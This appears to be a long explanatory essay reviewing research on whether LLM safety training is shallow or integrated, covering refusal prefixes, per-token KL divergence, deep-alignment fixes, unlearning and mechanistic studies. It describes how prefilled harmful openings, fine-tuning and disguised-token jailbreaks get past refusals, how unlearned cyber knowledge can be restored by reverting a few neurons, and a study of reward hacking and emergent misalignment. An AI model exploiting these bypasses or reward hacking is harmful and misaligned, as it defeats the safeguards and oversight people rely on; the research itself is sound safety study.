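If rote learning ties knowledge to its original wording, a fact learned without any meaning should be the hardest kind to use. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 invented pairs of names for each of five relations, such as a person and their mother or a book and its author. The training text replaced the relation with a meaningless marker, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". After a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had gone through these pairs 20 times, its average accuracy was 0.36 when asked for the facts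 in ordinary language.

Next they fine-tuned the model for one pass on 50 of the pairs from each relation, using a single meaningful prompt, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Accuracy was 0.76 on the facts left out of this step, which the model had only ever seen with the marker. It had evidently learned what the marker stood for and applied that meaning to every fact it had learned with it. One example could be enough. After eight passes over a single fact about an author, the model answered about three-quarters of differently worded questions about all 100.

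More repetition also helped, even after it had stopped improving recall. After six passes, the model could complete every author fact from the marker, and fine-tuning then took it to 0.89 on reworded questions. After 20 passes, its recall was the same, but it reached 0.98 on those questions after fine-tuning. This may be because the repetition had already begun to group the facts by relation in the model's activations. Wu and colleagues measured how much more alike two facts from the same relation were than two facts from different relations. This difference rose from 0.058 before training to 0.191 after 20 passes, when the model had not yet seen a single meaningful question.

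"Rote" is better understood as describing how a model holds something at one moment than as a permanent defect, because later training can change it. The experimenters made the material as rote as they could, and a small amount of later training made it usable. Children who chant their times tables before they understand multiplication may benefit in a similar way.

It's less clear why fine-tuning on questions never made most of the facts available to Allen-Zhu and Li's models, which had also memorised their text perfectly. The likeliest explanation is that the cues differed. Wu and colleagues put only a marker between the name and the answer, while most facts in the biographies came several sentences after the name. The birth date, which always came first, was the easiest to recover, at 33%. Wu and colleagues also started with models that had been trained on a great deal of text and had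 already learned what a mother is, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li trained theirs from scratch.

The memorised facts did not become fully integrated either. When the model had learned who a child's mother was and had to name the child given the mother, accuracy rose from 0% to only 26%, even though the fine-tuning included examples of reversed questions. The model combined two facts correctly 36% of the time after 20 passes over the first fact, and 14% of the time without those passes. With the same facts in its prompt, it scored 100% on the reversed questions and 95% on combining facts. The model could therefore retrieve memorised facts in new words, but it still reasoned poorly with them.

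If refusals behave like these facts, a model that learned them by rote might need only a few well-chosen examples to apply them widely. An attacker could exploit the same flexibility. Wu and colleagues took a model that had memorised 100 mother-child pairs and trained it to say, for 50 of the pairs, that one was abusing the other. The model then made the same claim about the remaining 50 pairs, and still correctly answered the harmless question of who was whose mother.

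### Transfer at equal recall

In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared training methods by training Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model with 4 billion weights, on 64 competitive programming problems. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitated worked Python solutions, while in reinforcement learning (RL), it earned a reward when its own program passed the tests. They saved versions during training and compared those that solved the original problems about equally often, though these versions could still differ in how much practice they had had.

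They then moved away from the originals in steps. The model had to solve the same problem in C++, another programming language, then the same problem inside a different story, then a different problem of the same type, and finally an unrelated problem. They also tried in-context learning, in which the weights stay as they are and the prompt contains a solved example. These are the shares of problems solved, with SFT and RL matched at about 60% on the originals:

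| Method | Original | In C++ | New story | Same type | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26% | 24% | 29% | 24% | 22% |
| SFT | 61% | 41% | 31% | 19% | 22% |
| RL | 60% | 54% | 38% | 33% | 35% |
| Matching example in prompt | 65% | 57% | 63% | 17% | 10% |

SFT lost nearly all of its benefit when the story changed. It had learned to choose the right sort of algorithm for the original problems, but with a new story it chose wrongly about as often as the untrained model, while the RL model kept most of its improvement. The SFT model seems to have recognised the old problems by their wording, much as Wertheimer's pupils recognised a parallelogram by the side it stood on. It also made more basic coding errors. On average, 17.6% of its C++ programs failed to compile, compared with 5.5% for RL. Zhang and colleagues think that imitating Python solutions had interfered with its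 C++.

When Zhang and colleagues used SFT on correct solutions that the model had written itself, the model kept more of its ability on distant problems, and only 6.8% of its C++ programs failed to compile. Some of the damage therefore came from imitating text the model hadn't written, so it would be a mistake to conclude that SFT is rote and RL is integrated. Calling RL integrated because it did better here would also make the argument circular again.

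RL's lead on the most distant problems depended on the amount of training data. The psychology suggests that the gap between two learners should open on moderately distant problems and close again on very distant ones. With 64 training problems, RL was still 13 or 14 percentage points ahead on the two most distant sets. With 256 problems, RL stayed ahead in C++ and, by a smaller margin, on the new stories, but the two methods' scores on the distant sets converged, which fits the prediction better.

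The model with a matching example in its prompt resembles a student with the fortress story on the desk. It did well when the problem had a new story, but it did worse than the untrained model when the example and the problem no longer shared a solution. In a version where the prompt contained only the example's code, telling the model how the example and the problem were related raised its score on new stories from 64% to 72%. Part of the difficulty was therefore noticing the connection, as Gick and Holyoak found with their hint.

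Another result makes teaching look less reliable as evidence of integration. When Zhang and colleagues added either the key idea or an outline of the algorithm to the problems during RL, the model reached the same recall in 60 or 70 steps instead of 170. But it did worse on the two most distant sets than it had without help, perhaps because it had less need to work out the principle itself.

### From facts and skills to safety

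Wu and colleagues studied only facts, and Zhang and colleagues studied only programming. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they tested isolated facts, and that uses in AI safety may require whole systems of belief, or values. A truth probe is hard to adapt to values, because "I should decline this" isn't true or false in the way a claim about baking temperature is. Researchers probe safety-trained models for signs that they recognise harm, but a model could recognise that a request is harmful and still help with it, just as it could recite a constitution and not follow it.

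*Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) comes closer to safety training. It trained a model on an artificial rule that required some action only when a condition held. Ramnauth and Scassellati scored separately whether the model learned the rule, whether it applied the rule in new cases, and whether it held back when the rule didn't apply. Holding back in this way resembles not refusing a harmless request. When they trained only the late layers of the network, the model learned the action 93% of the time but held back correctly in only about 64% of cases. Training only the middle layers raised correct holding back to 86%, though the model learned the action slightly less well. A model can evidently learn what to do better than it learns when to do it, and a single refusal score would not show the difference. Ramnauth and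 Scassellati leave effects on safety itself to future work.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) applied the behavioural tests of belief depth to a belief about good conduct. The paper studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this can start behaving badly in unrelated situations, which is called emergent misalignment. A prompt during training that describes the hacking as acceptable can prevent this. To test whether a belief planted beforehand would protect a model in the same way, Jose and Stastny trained a Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws.

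The model passed the researchers' tests by speaking well of reward hacking when asked directly, applying the idea in related tasks, and defending it in debate. The researchers then used RL to teach it to cheat on coding problems, and it behaved worse elsewhere. Its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. The documents had already made the model behave worse in one blackmail test before RL began. With that test excluded, RL still raised the score by 0.134 with the documents and by 0.033 without them.

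The same technique did work when there was no existing association to overcome. Jose and Stastny wrote other documents linking reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, which the original model didn't associate with each other. After RL, models trained on these documents reasoned that way much more often. Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining had strongly associated reward hacking with bad behaviour, and that 200 million tokens of documents could change what the model said about reward hacking without weakening that association. They tried only one model and one set of coding tasks, and a company could train on far more text.

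If they are right, a model can draw inferences from a belief and defend it under pressure while an older association still governs what it learns next. Tests of generality and robustness would then poorly predict how well safety training holds up under further training. Testing how a model generalises from a later round of training might reveal more, but anyone who uses that result to classify the model's learning as integrated can't also count it as a successful prediction.

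## How much does safety training change a model's replies?

Jose and Stastny's experiment suggests that the amount of training material is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. Researchers have measured the change itself by comparing the model's probabilities at each position in a reply before and after safety training, or by estimating how much information someone would have to add to the base model to get the same behaviour. By both measures the change is often small, but that doesn't necessarily mean the model learned safety by rote.

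### Where in the reply the change falls

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence sums up in one number how far the safety-trained model's probabilities for the next token depart from the base model's:

$$D_k=\sum_{v}\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the divergence is in nats. It is zero if the two models have identical probability distributions at position $k$.

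In an invented example, a safety-trained model opens its reply with a refusal with probability 0.96, and the base model does so with probability 0.05. If we treat all other openings as one alternative, the KL divergence between the models is 0.96 ln(0.96/0.05) + 0.04 ln(0.04/0.95), or about 2.7 nats. Twenty tokens later, the trained model gives a particular next word a probability of 0.30, and the base model gives it 0.28. The divergence there, calculated the same way, is about 0.001 nats, more than two thousand times smaller.

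Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base versions. They paired each of 330 harmful instructions with a harmful answer written by another model, and computed the divergence between the two versions at each token of that answer. For both models, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later on. A chat model would almost never begin such an answer, but the low values later on mean that if it were already partway through one, it would continue much as the base model does.

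The chat models also begin their refusals in nearly the same words every time. Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful instructions, and Gemma with "I am unable" on 96.7%. Qi and colleagues gave the base models openings like these and let them write the rest. These are the shares of replies that were harmful:

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
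| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The base models had learned from ordinary text that people who start by declining don't usually go on to give instructions. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making the model likely to start with a refusal. In the extreme case, it would cut the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero and leave the model's predictions after that token unchanged. The probability of the whole answer would then be zero, so the model would pass a test of harmful questions. Several known exploits work because safety training does little to stop a harmful reply once it has begun without the usual refusal.

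The divergence doesn't show whether a change makes replies safer. Chat training also teaches a model the tone and layout of an assistant's reply, and some of the early difference may come from that. The experiment with supplied openings is better evidence because it measured harmful replies directly.

### Why the later tokens change so little

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the examples used in SFT and the rewards used in RL. People who write SFT examples don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through, so the training data doesn't show the model how to recover from a bad start. In RL, once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful beginning, so there is almost nothing to penalise.

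This explains why a model doesn't learn to back out of a harmful answer, but not why the later tokens of a refusal change so little when SFT trains the model on every token. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, attribute this to the model's tendency to continue in whatever direction a text has already taken. SFT pushes up a token's score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05 and a word in the middle 0.97, the push is 0.95 for the first word and only 0.03 for the middle one.

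Lyu and colleagues checked this on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. In the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5, for both kinds of reply. They also proved that if the base model gives every later token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, training can shift the later probabilities only at a rate below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ limits how strongly the weights affect the scores. This limit is tight when $\epsilon$ is tiny, but the measured probabilities correspond to $\epsilon=0.5$, where the limit is $C$ and guarantees no reduction. Lyu and colleagues accept that their measurements match the theorem's assumption only loosely.

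Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, argue instead that the training signal weakens over the course of the reply. An early token affects every prediction after it, so many terms of the training objective act on the weights that produce it, while a late token mostly affects its own term. On Llama 3.1 8B, Bach and colleagues measured a divergence of about 1.8 at the start of the reply and about 0.5 some 20 tokens in, so the later tokens had also changed, but less.

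Bach and colleagues also looked for tokens that the base model still rates more highly than the trained model does, and treated them as a sign of unfinished safety learning. Most were line breaks, quotation marks and other formatting. Each model's probabilities add up to one, so any change in training leaves the base model's probabilities higher for some tokens, and finding them doesn't prove that something is wrong. Bach and colleagues got a more informative result by lowering these tokens' scores as the model wrote. On a test in which the reply had already begun badly, harmful replies fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most general benchmark scores moved by about a point or less. Lowering the scores amplifies changes that chat training had already made. Training therefore seems to make the model favour safer text later in the reply too, but too weakly to turn a harmful reply into a safe one.

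Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves a related result for training that scores a whole reply for harm. If $H$ is the harm done by the finished reply, the training signal at position $t$ is

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[H\mid x,y_{\le t}],\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

The first term is the expected harm once token $t$ is chosen, and the second is the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely. If the earlier tokens already determine how harmful the reply will be, the expected harm doesn't depend on token $t$, and the signal is zero.

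All these explanations are about how training works, so they would apply whether or not a model understands harm well. On Lyu and colleagues' account, a small change late in the reply can even result from what the model already knows, because a base model that is better at continuing a refusal has less to learn about the rest of the reply.

### Training that reaches further

If the training examples cause the problem, different examples should fix it. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which the reply starts with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switches abruptly to a refusal. Half the time they left out the harmful start. They trained the chat version of Llama-2-7B a little further on these examples, mixed with ordinary requests paired with the model's own earlier answers to keep it from changing in other ways.

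The original chat model gave a harmful reply 42.1% of the time when the first five tokens of the reply were already harmful, and 57.0% of the time when the first 40 were. The retrained model did so 2.8% and 4.5% of the time, and its scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. It also diverged from the base model much more at later token positions than the original chat model did, as Qi and colleagues had intended.

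It's less clear what the model had learned from these examples. It might have learned to stop whenever it found itself writing something harmful, or only to recover from a bad start. Lyu and colleagues tested this by putting the harmful text partway through a refusal. They gave the same Llama model three kinds of further training and measured how often it went on to produce harm after 25 harmful tokens:

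| Further training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 76.6% |
| Recovering from a harmful start | 3.8% | 18.4% |
| Recovering from harmful text at any point | 6.5% | 2.7% |

Each model did best in the situations it was trained on. Thorndike and Woodworth's theory predicts this, and it also fits the third row, since "any point" includes points near the start. But even the model trained only on bad starts cut its failures inside a refusal from 76.6% to 18.4%, so it had learned something more general than how to begin a reply. Safety training can therefore affect later parts of a reply and still depend partly on the layout of the examples, so an effect deep in a reply doesn't show that the training is integrated with what the model knows.

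Qi and colleagues also approached the question from the other direction. If the first few tokens matter so much, then holding them steady while someone fine-tunes the model for another purpose should preserve its safety. They replaced the usual SFT objective with

$$-\sum_t\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

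where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta_t$ sets how firmly to hold position $t$. Each token gets the ordinary SFT push multiplied by a weight, which starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was in the safety-trained model. If fine-tuning has made a token ten times likelier, the weight is about 0.02 when $\beta_t$ is 2, and 0.89 when it is 0.1.

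Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Fine-tuning Llama on dialogue summaries had raised its rate of harmful replies to 23.4%. With this objective, the rate after fine-tuning was 3.2%, and the model learned to summarise almost as well. The strong constraints covered only the first five tokens, so this is good evidence that much of Llama's measured safety depends on those tokens.

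### Models that reason before they reply

Llama-2 and Gemma start answering immediately, but many newer models first write a long passage of reasoning that can cover whether a request is harmful. In those models, safety training might affect much more than the opening phrase.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion weights. They trained a probe on the activations at the first reasoning token to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. Given one request that the model went on to refuse and one that it went on to answer, the probe correctly identified which was which 84% to 95% of the time. The first word itself was almost no help in predicting refusal, so the model was apparently already inclined to refuse or answer before it wrote anything a reader could interpret.

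Ri and colleagues then cut the reasoning off at various points and had the model finish its answer eight times from each point. They measured how open the outcome still was with $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of answers that were refusals. This value is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2, which is about the value for 95 refusals in every 100 answers. The text often made the outcome look more open than this. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning passages switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, but 71% to 92% of these switches had no significant effect on the answer.

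A quick decision can still be a good one, because some requests are clear enough to settle immediately, as Ri and colleagues point out. A doctor who recognises measles at a glance is still using medical knowledge. It's more worrying that no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones when it reasoned first. Three became more compliant, while GPT-OSS-20B became more inclined to refuse. Ri and colleagues tested only fairly small models, so much larger ones may behave differently.

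*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used probes to track refusal through the reasoning. It found that many poorly aligned models identified harmful requests and kept a strong refusal signal until the last few tokens before the answer, where the signal dropped sharply. This and Ri and colleagues' finding can both be true, because their probe predicts what the model will do, and a model that usually complies in the end is predictable from the start. Training on only the examples with the largest drop, 1.7% of the usual safety data, gave an improvement comparable to training on the full set.

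Like Qi and colleagues, but unlike either of these sets of experiments, *ShallowDefend* (2026) compares a safety-trained model with its base model position by position. Its model has to assess a conversation before giving a decision. The difference between the two models was spread across the assessment, peaked near the token that states the decision, and then faded. The change still clusters around the decision, but the decision comes later than it did in Qi and colleagues' comparison.

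A model can also give a safe answer after unsafe reasoning, which a test of the answer alone would miss. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (2026) uses the term "superficial safety alignment" for models whose reasoning remains unethical and may leak harmful information. It proposes training the reasoning and the answer together.

### How much information the change adds

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that chat training mostly selects how a model expresses what it already knows. If so, a small number of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 examples, and human judges rated its replies as good as GPT-4's or better on 43% of prompts. Adding more examples of the same kind didn't necessarily improve the replies, but adding more varied ones did. The model was more likely to give an unsafe reply when a prompt only implied malicious intent.

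Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that ratings of chat replies mostly reward style. They trained one Llama model on Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. The first solved 14.7% of a set of school maths problems and the second 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the first model's 84.4% of the time and the second's 0.24%. In further tests, formatting errors nearly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving as the training set grew. Across maths, coding and other tasks, accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples, with no sudden levelling off. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

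The disagreement is partly about how good a result has to be. Task complexity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score, makes this explicit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues call a model adaptable to a task $T$ at score $\delta$ if $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)\le b$ for some program length $b$. The hypothesis then says that many tasks that would need a very long program without the model need only a short one with it. The information that the model holds about the task is the difference:

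$$I(T_\delta;\theta)=C(T_\delta)-C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$$

Both sides can then be right. Vergara-Browne and colleagues got the larger Olmo 3 model to 78.4% on school maths with a program about the size of one small image file, and even their longest programs did little better. Most of the improvement takes little information, but the last part may take far more.

The pretrained version of the smaller Olmo 3 needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best maths score. After the full course of later training had turned it into an assistant, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference. The later training included similar maths problems, which may explain some of this change. Otherwise, the training seems to have made an existing ability much easier to reach.

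None of those tasks was about safety. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, did include it. They kept all the layers of a base model fixed except the last one, which turns the final activations into scores for the next token, and trained that layer to imitate the chat model. They call whatever the model gains this way superficial knowledge, since the layers that relate words to one another stay the same. These are their results for Llama-2 with 13 billion weights:

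| Measure | Base model | Only the last layer changed | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Toxicity score | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| School maths, correct | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 23% | 55% | 71% |

Changing the last layer was enough to match the chat model on safety and toxicity, but not on maths or truthfulness. The gap in truthfulness is less certain than the gap in maths, because in the 7-billion-parameter version the altered model scored 66% and the chat model 68%. In maths, the altered model set out its steps in the chat model's style but still made arithmetic mistakes. The base and chat models differed most in the early tokens, and the new layer removed nearly all of the difference over about the first ten tokens but less of it later.

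"Superficial" here describes where the change is, which is a poor guide to its size. The last layer of the smaller Llama-2 has about 131 million weights, because it holds 4,096 numbers for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that retraining only that layer produced neither short programs nor high accuracy, and they see no reason to limit "superficial" to what a single layer can extract.

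Safety scores also need care because refusals are easy to produce. A program that starts every reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" has to store only 25 characters, or 200 bits, plus a line or two of code. It would cut the harmful replies of base Llama-2-7B to 2.1%, but it would also refuse harmless requests, such as one for a soup recipe. Task complexity is informative about safety only if the score also counts how the model handles harmless requests. Most of the program would then have to deal with when to refuse, and its required length would depend on how well the base model already separated harmful requests from harmless ones.

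*Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (Li and Kim, 2024) proposes that safety training should teach an otherwise unsafe model to make a yes-or-no choice between fulfilling a request and refusing it, and give it a few standard ways to refuse. A choice made once can be wrong by the middle of the reply, and Li calls in a North Carolina State University press release for methods that let a model reconsider throughout.

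### Does a small change mean rote learning?

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used RL to train a Qwen model on 7,500 school maths problems while adjusting only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes (208 bits). The model's accuracy on new problems rose from 76% to 91%. Memorising unrelated answers requires storing something for each one, and 208 bits is less than 0.03 of a bit per training problem. The 13 numbers therefore can't contain the answers, and must have changed how the model used abilities it already had.

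Some of the gain may come from a better answer format, since the same untrained model scored 88.2% in an earlier study that Morris and colleagues cite. But a model trained on harder problems, again with 13 adjustable numbers, also improved on several competition tests. SFT did worse with so few adjustable numbers, reaching only 83% on the school problems. Morris and colleagues suspect that a model imitating a worked answer has to absorb all its details, including the irrelevant ones, while a model trained with a reward can learn just what matters.

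A small change can have a large effect when it connects to something the learner already knows. If a head waiter says "no nuts for table six", a waiter who knows about food will also keep back the pesto and the marzipan. Another waiter might hear the same five words and only check the menu for the word "nuts", which won't keep the guest safe. Wu and colleagues found something similar when they had a model memorise facts with a meaningless marker. One meaningful example was enough to make most of those facts usable.

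We therefore can't tell from the size of a change whether safety training is rote or integrated. A short rule could depend on a general concept of harm or on the word "bomb". The answer depends on which of these the training has connected refusal to, and there is some evidence that the concept is available. The layer that Chen and colleagues retrained made the model refuse every harmful question and also improved its maths, so the model can't simply have refused everything. The layer must have picked up on a difference already present in the base model's activations. But burglary is easy to tell from arithmetic, and this result doesn't show that the model could tell a burglar's question from a locksmith's. *SaRO* (2025) found that even a base model without safety training became significantly safer when its prompt included reasoning about safety, so it could use such ideas when the prompt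 supplied them.

But a model can have the concept and fail to use it. *Any-Depth Alignment* found a signal of harm deep in harmful replies, but it was overwhelmingly in the assistant-turn tokens that the researchers had inserted, with little in the ordinary words of the reply. Gick and Holyoak's students similarly needed a hint to use what they knew. The 13 safety examples in Zhou and colleagues' training set may have connected refusal to open malice but not to implied malice.

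The most direct evidence on the other side comes from *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), which switched off the neurons that matter most for a model's reasoning. The model reasoned much worse but refused about as well as before, and the paper concludes that the model's safety doesn't rest on genuine reasoning. This is evidence against the idea that the model works out the consequences of each request before refusing. It is weaker evidence against a link between refusals and the concept of harm, because recognising something as harmful may not take much reasoning.

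The size of the change may matter more for whether safety training lasts. A change that takes only a few bytes to make might take only a few bytes to reverse, even if it connects to a concept the model understands well.

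## What does safety training change inside the network?

Two models can give nearly the same replies but compute them differently, so researchers also compare the networks themselves before and after training. In each layer of a language model, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's activations separately. An MLP is two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear step between them, and the numbers it computes at that step are its neurons. The attention heads and the MLP both add their results to a running total, called the residual stream, which goes on to the next layer.

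### A thin layer over an old ability

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models whose abilities they knew exactly. They trained some on strings from an artificial grammar and built others with Tracr, a tool that turns a short program into a network's weights. One Tracr network could count how often a certain letter occurs in a string, and they fine-tuned it to count a different letter.

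Some of the fine-tuning data was built so that the two counts always differed by the same amount. If every string has two more b's than a's, a model can keep counting a's and add 2 to get the number of b's. This gives the right answer, 5, for a string with three a's and five b's. It also gives 5 for a string with three a's and one b, where the right answer is 1.

Fine-tuning tended to add a minimal step, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper, on top of the old ability. The wrapper usually involved only a few weights or neurons in the second half of the network. A probe could still read the old answer from the activations. When the experimenters pruned those few weights, or briefly retrained the model on its original data, the model went back to doing the original task. The old ability also returned quickly in models trained on TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories.

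A wrapper that adds 2 is rote, but not every wrapper has to be. If $f_C$ is the old ability and $g$ is the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes $g(f_C(x))$ on input $x$. Jain and colleagues call the old ability strongly relevant if some $g$ gives the right answer on everything the new task could contain, and weakly relevant if $g$ works only on the training examples. If the task is to continue a passage in the same mood, recognising the mood is strongly relevant, while spotting negative words is only weakly relevant. Similarly, recognising harm is strongly relevant to refusing, while spotting alarming words is only weakly relevant.

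The survival of the old ability doesn't show whether safety training is shallow, either. A pharmacist who refuses to supply poisons has to know which drugs are poisonous. Surviving knowledge is a bigger problem for unlearning, in which developers try to delete dangerous knowledge from a model.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge. On the usual multiple-choice test, some of these models scored close to the 25% that guessing would give. They also dropped the letters A to D and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer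 first on most of the questions they had known before unlearning. The same report describes a few models in which returning several dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state put some of the suppressed answers back in first place.

The methods that scored best on the usual test seem to have created something like a hidden switch in the models. Text about cybersecurity triggers the switch, which disrupts the model's computation but leaves the facts in place. The other nine models may have lost the knowledge, or they may still contain it in a form this test can't detect. These experiments are good evidence that the wrapper result extends to realistic models, at least for unlearning. Refusal training isn't designed to delete knowledge, so we should expect a model that refuses to retain it, whether its safety is rote or integrated.

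### How an unsafe request gets diverted

The counting experiments involved no refusals. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) built an artificial version of safety training that had a stand-in for them. Each instruction combines an operation with something to perform it on, and its safety depends on both. For example, "design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are safe. In the artificial language, the operations are tokens that stand for simple substitutions of one symbol for another, and a grammar generates the strings they apply to. The researchers trained small models to carry out the safe instructions and to answer the unsafe ones with a single "null" token in place of a refusal. They compared SFT, DPO and a form of unlearning.

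All three methods changed the MLP weights slightly, and the change mattered mainly for unsafe inputs. It moved their activations towards the null space of the weights that come next. The null space of a matrix $W$ is the set of all vectors $x$ for which $Wx=0$. In two dimensions, take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4\\8\end{pmatrix},\qquad W\begin{pmatrix}2\\-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

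The null space of this matrix is the line of all points $(t,-t)$. Whatever arrives on that line, $W$ turns it into zero.

Now suppose that an earlier matrix $A$ prepares the input for $W$, and that safety training adds a small change $\Delta$ to it:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\0&-3\end{pmatrix},\qquad A+\Delta=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

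Let the input be $(1,0)$ for the cycle request and $(0,1)$ for the bomb request. Before safety training, $A$ turns them into $(1,3)$ and $(3,1)$, and $W$ then turns both into $(4,8)$. The first column of $\Delta$ is zero, so training changes nothing for the cycle request. The bomb request now becomes $(2,-2)$, which $W$ turns into zero. In a real MLP, there is a nonlinear step between the two matrices, and the activations only move towards the null space. But the effect is similar. For an unsafe request, the block contributes much less to an answer than it did before training, and the rest of the network can produce a refusal.

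The same example shows how a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training, can succeed. If a disguised request for a bomb is represented as $(0.9,0.1)$, the new weights turn it into $(1.1,2.5)$ and $W$ then produces $(3.6,7.2)$, which is nine-tenths of the normal output. Jain and colleagues found that the activations of jailbreaks resembled those of safe inputs, so the safety change had little effect on the jailbreaks.

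To judge whether a request was safe, the models in the study had to consider the operation and its object together, which takes more than a list of forbidden words. But the study also included a kind of jailbreak in which an unfamiliar token stood for a familiar operation, much as a request in another language can mean the same as one in English. The safety examples covered only the familiar token. If safety training had been tied to what the operation does, it should have applied to both tokens. Instead, the activations for these jailbreaks looked more like those for safe inputs, as we would expect if the training was tied to the specific tokens in its examples.

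Jain and colleagues repeated some of the analysis on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with 500 natural-language instructions, and the safe and unsafe instructions again formed separate clusters. Here too, the rest of chat training may account for part of the difference. Separate clusters also show only that the model processes the two sets of inputs differently, and they could form around the idea of harm or a topic such as weapons.

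### Small shifts, many altered features

Whether a change inside the network looks small depends partly on how researchers measure it. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small 26-layer chat model from Google, on four tasks: refusing harmful requests, solving maths problems, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and using software tools. Chopra compared the activations before and after fine-tuning using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

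The second comparison used a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that describes an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, many of which people can interpret. One might respond to apologies and another to legal disclaimers. Here each activation has 1,152 numbers and the dictionary has 262,144 features. These are the similarities after 2,000 training examples:

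| Measure and task | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.980 |
| Features, refusing harmful requests | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Features, maths | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| Features, sentence judgements | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |

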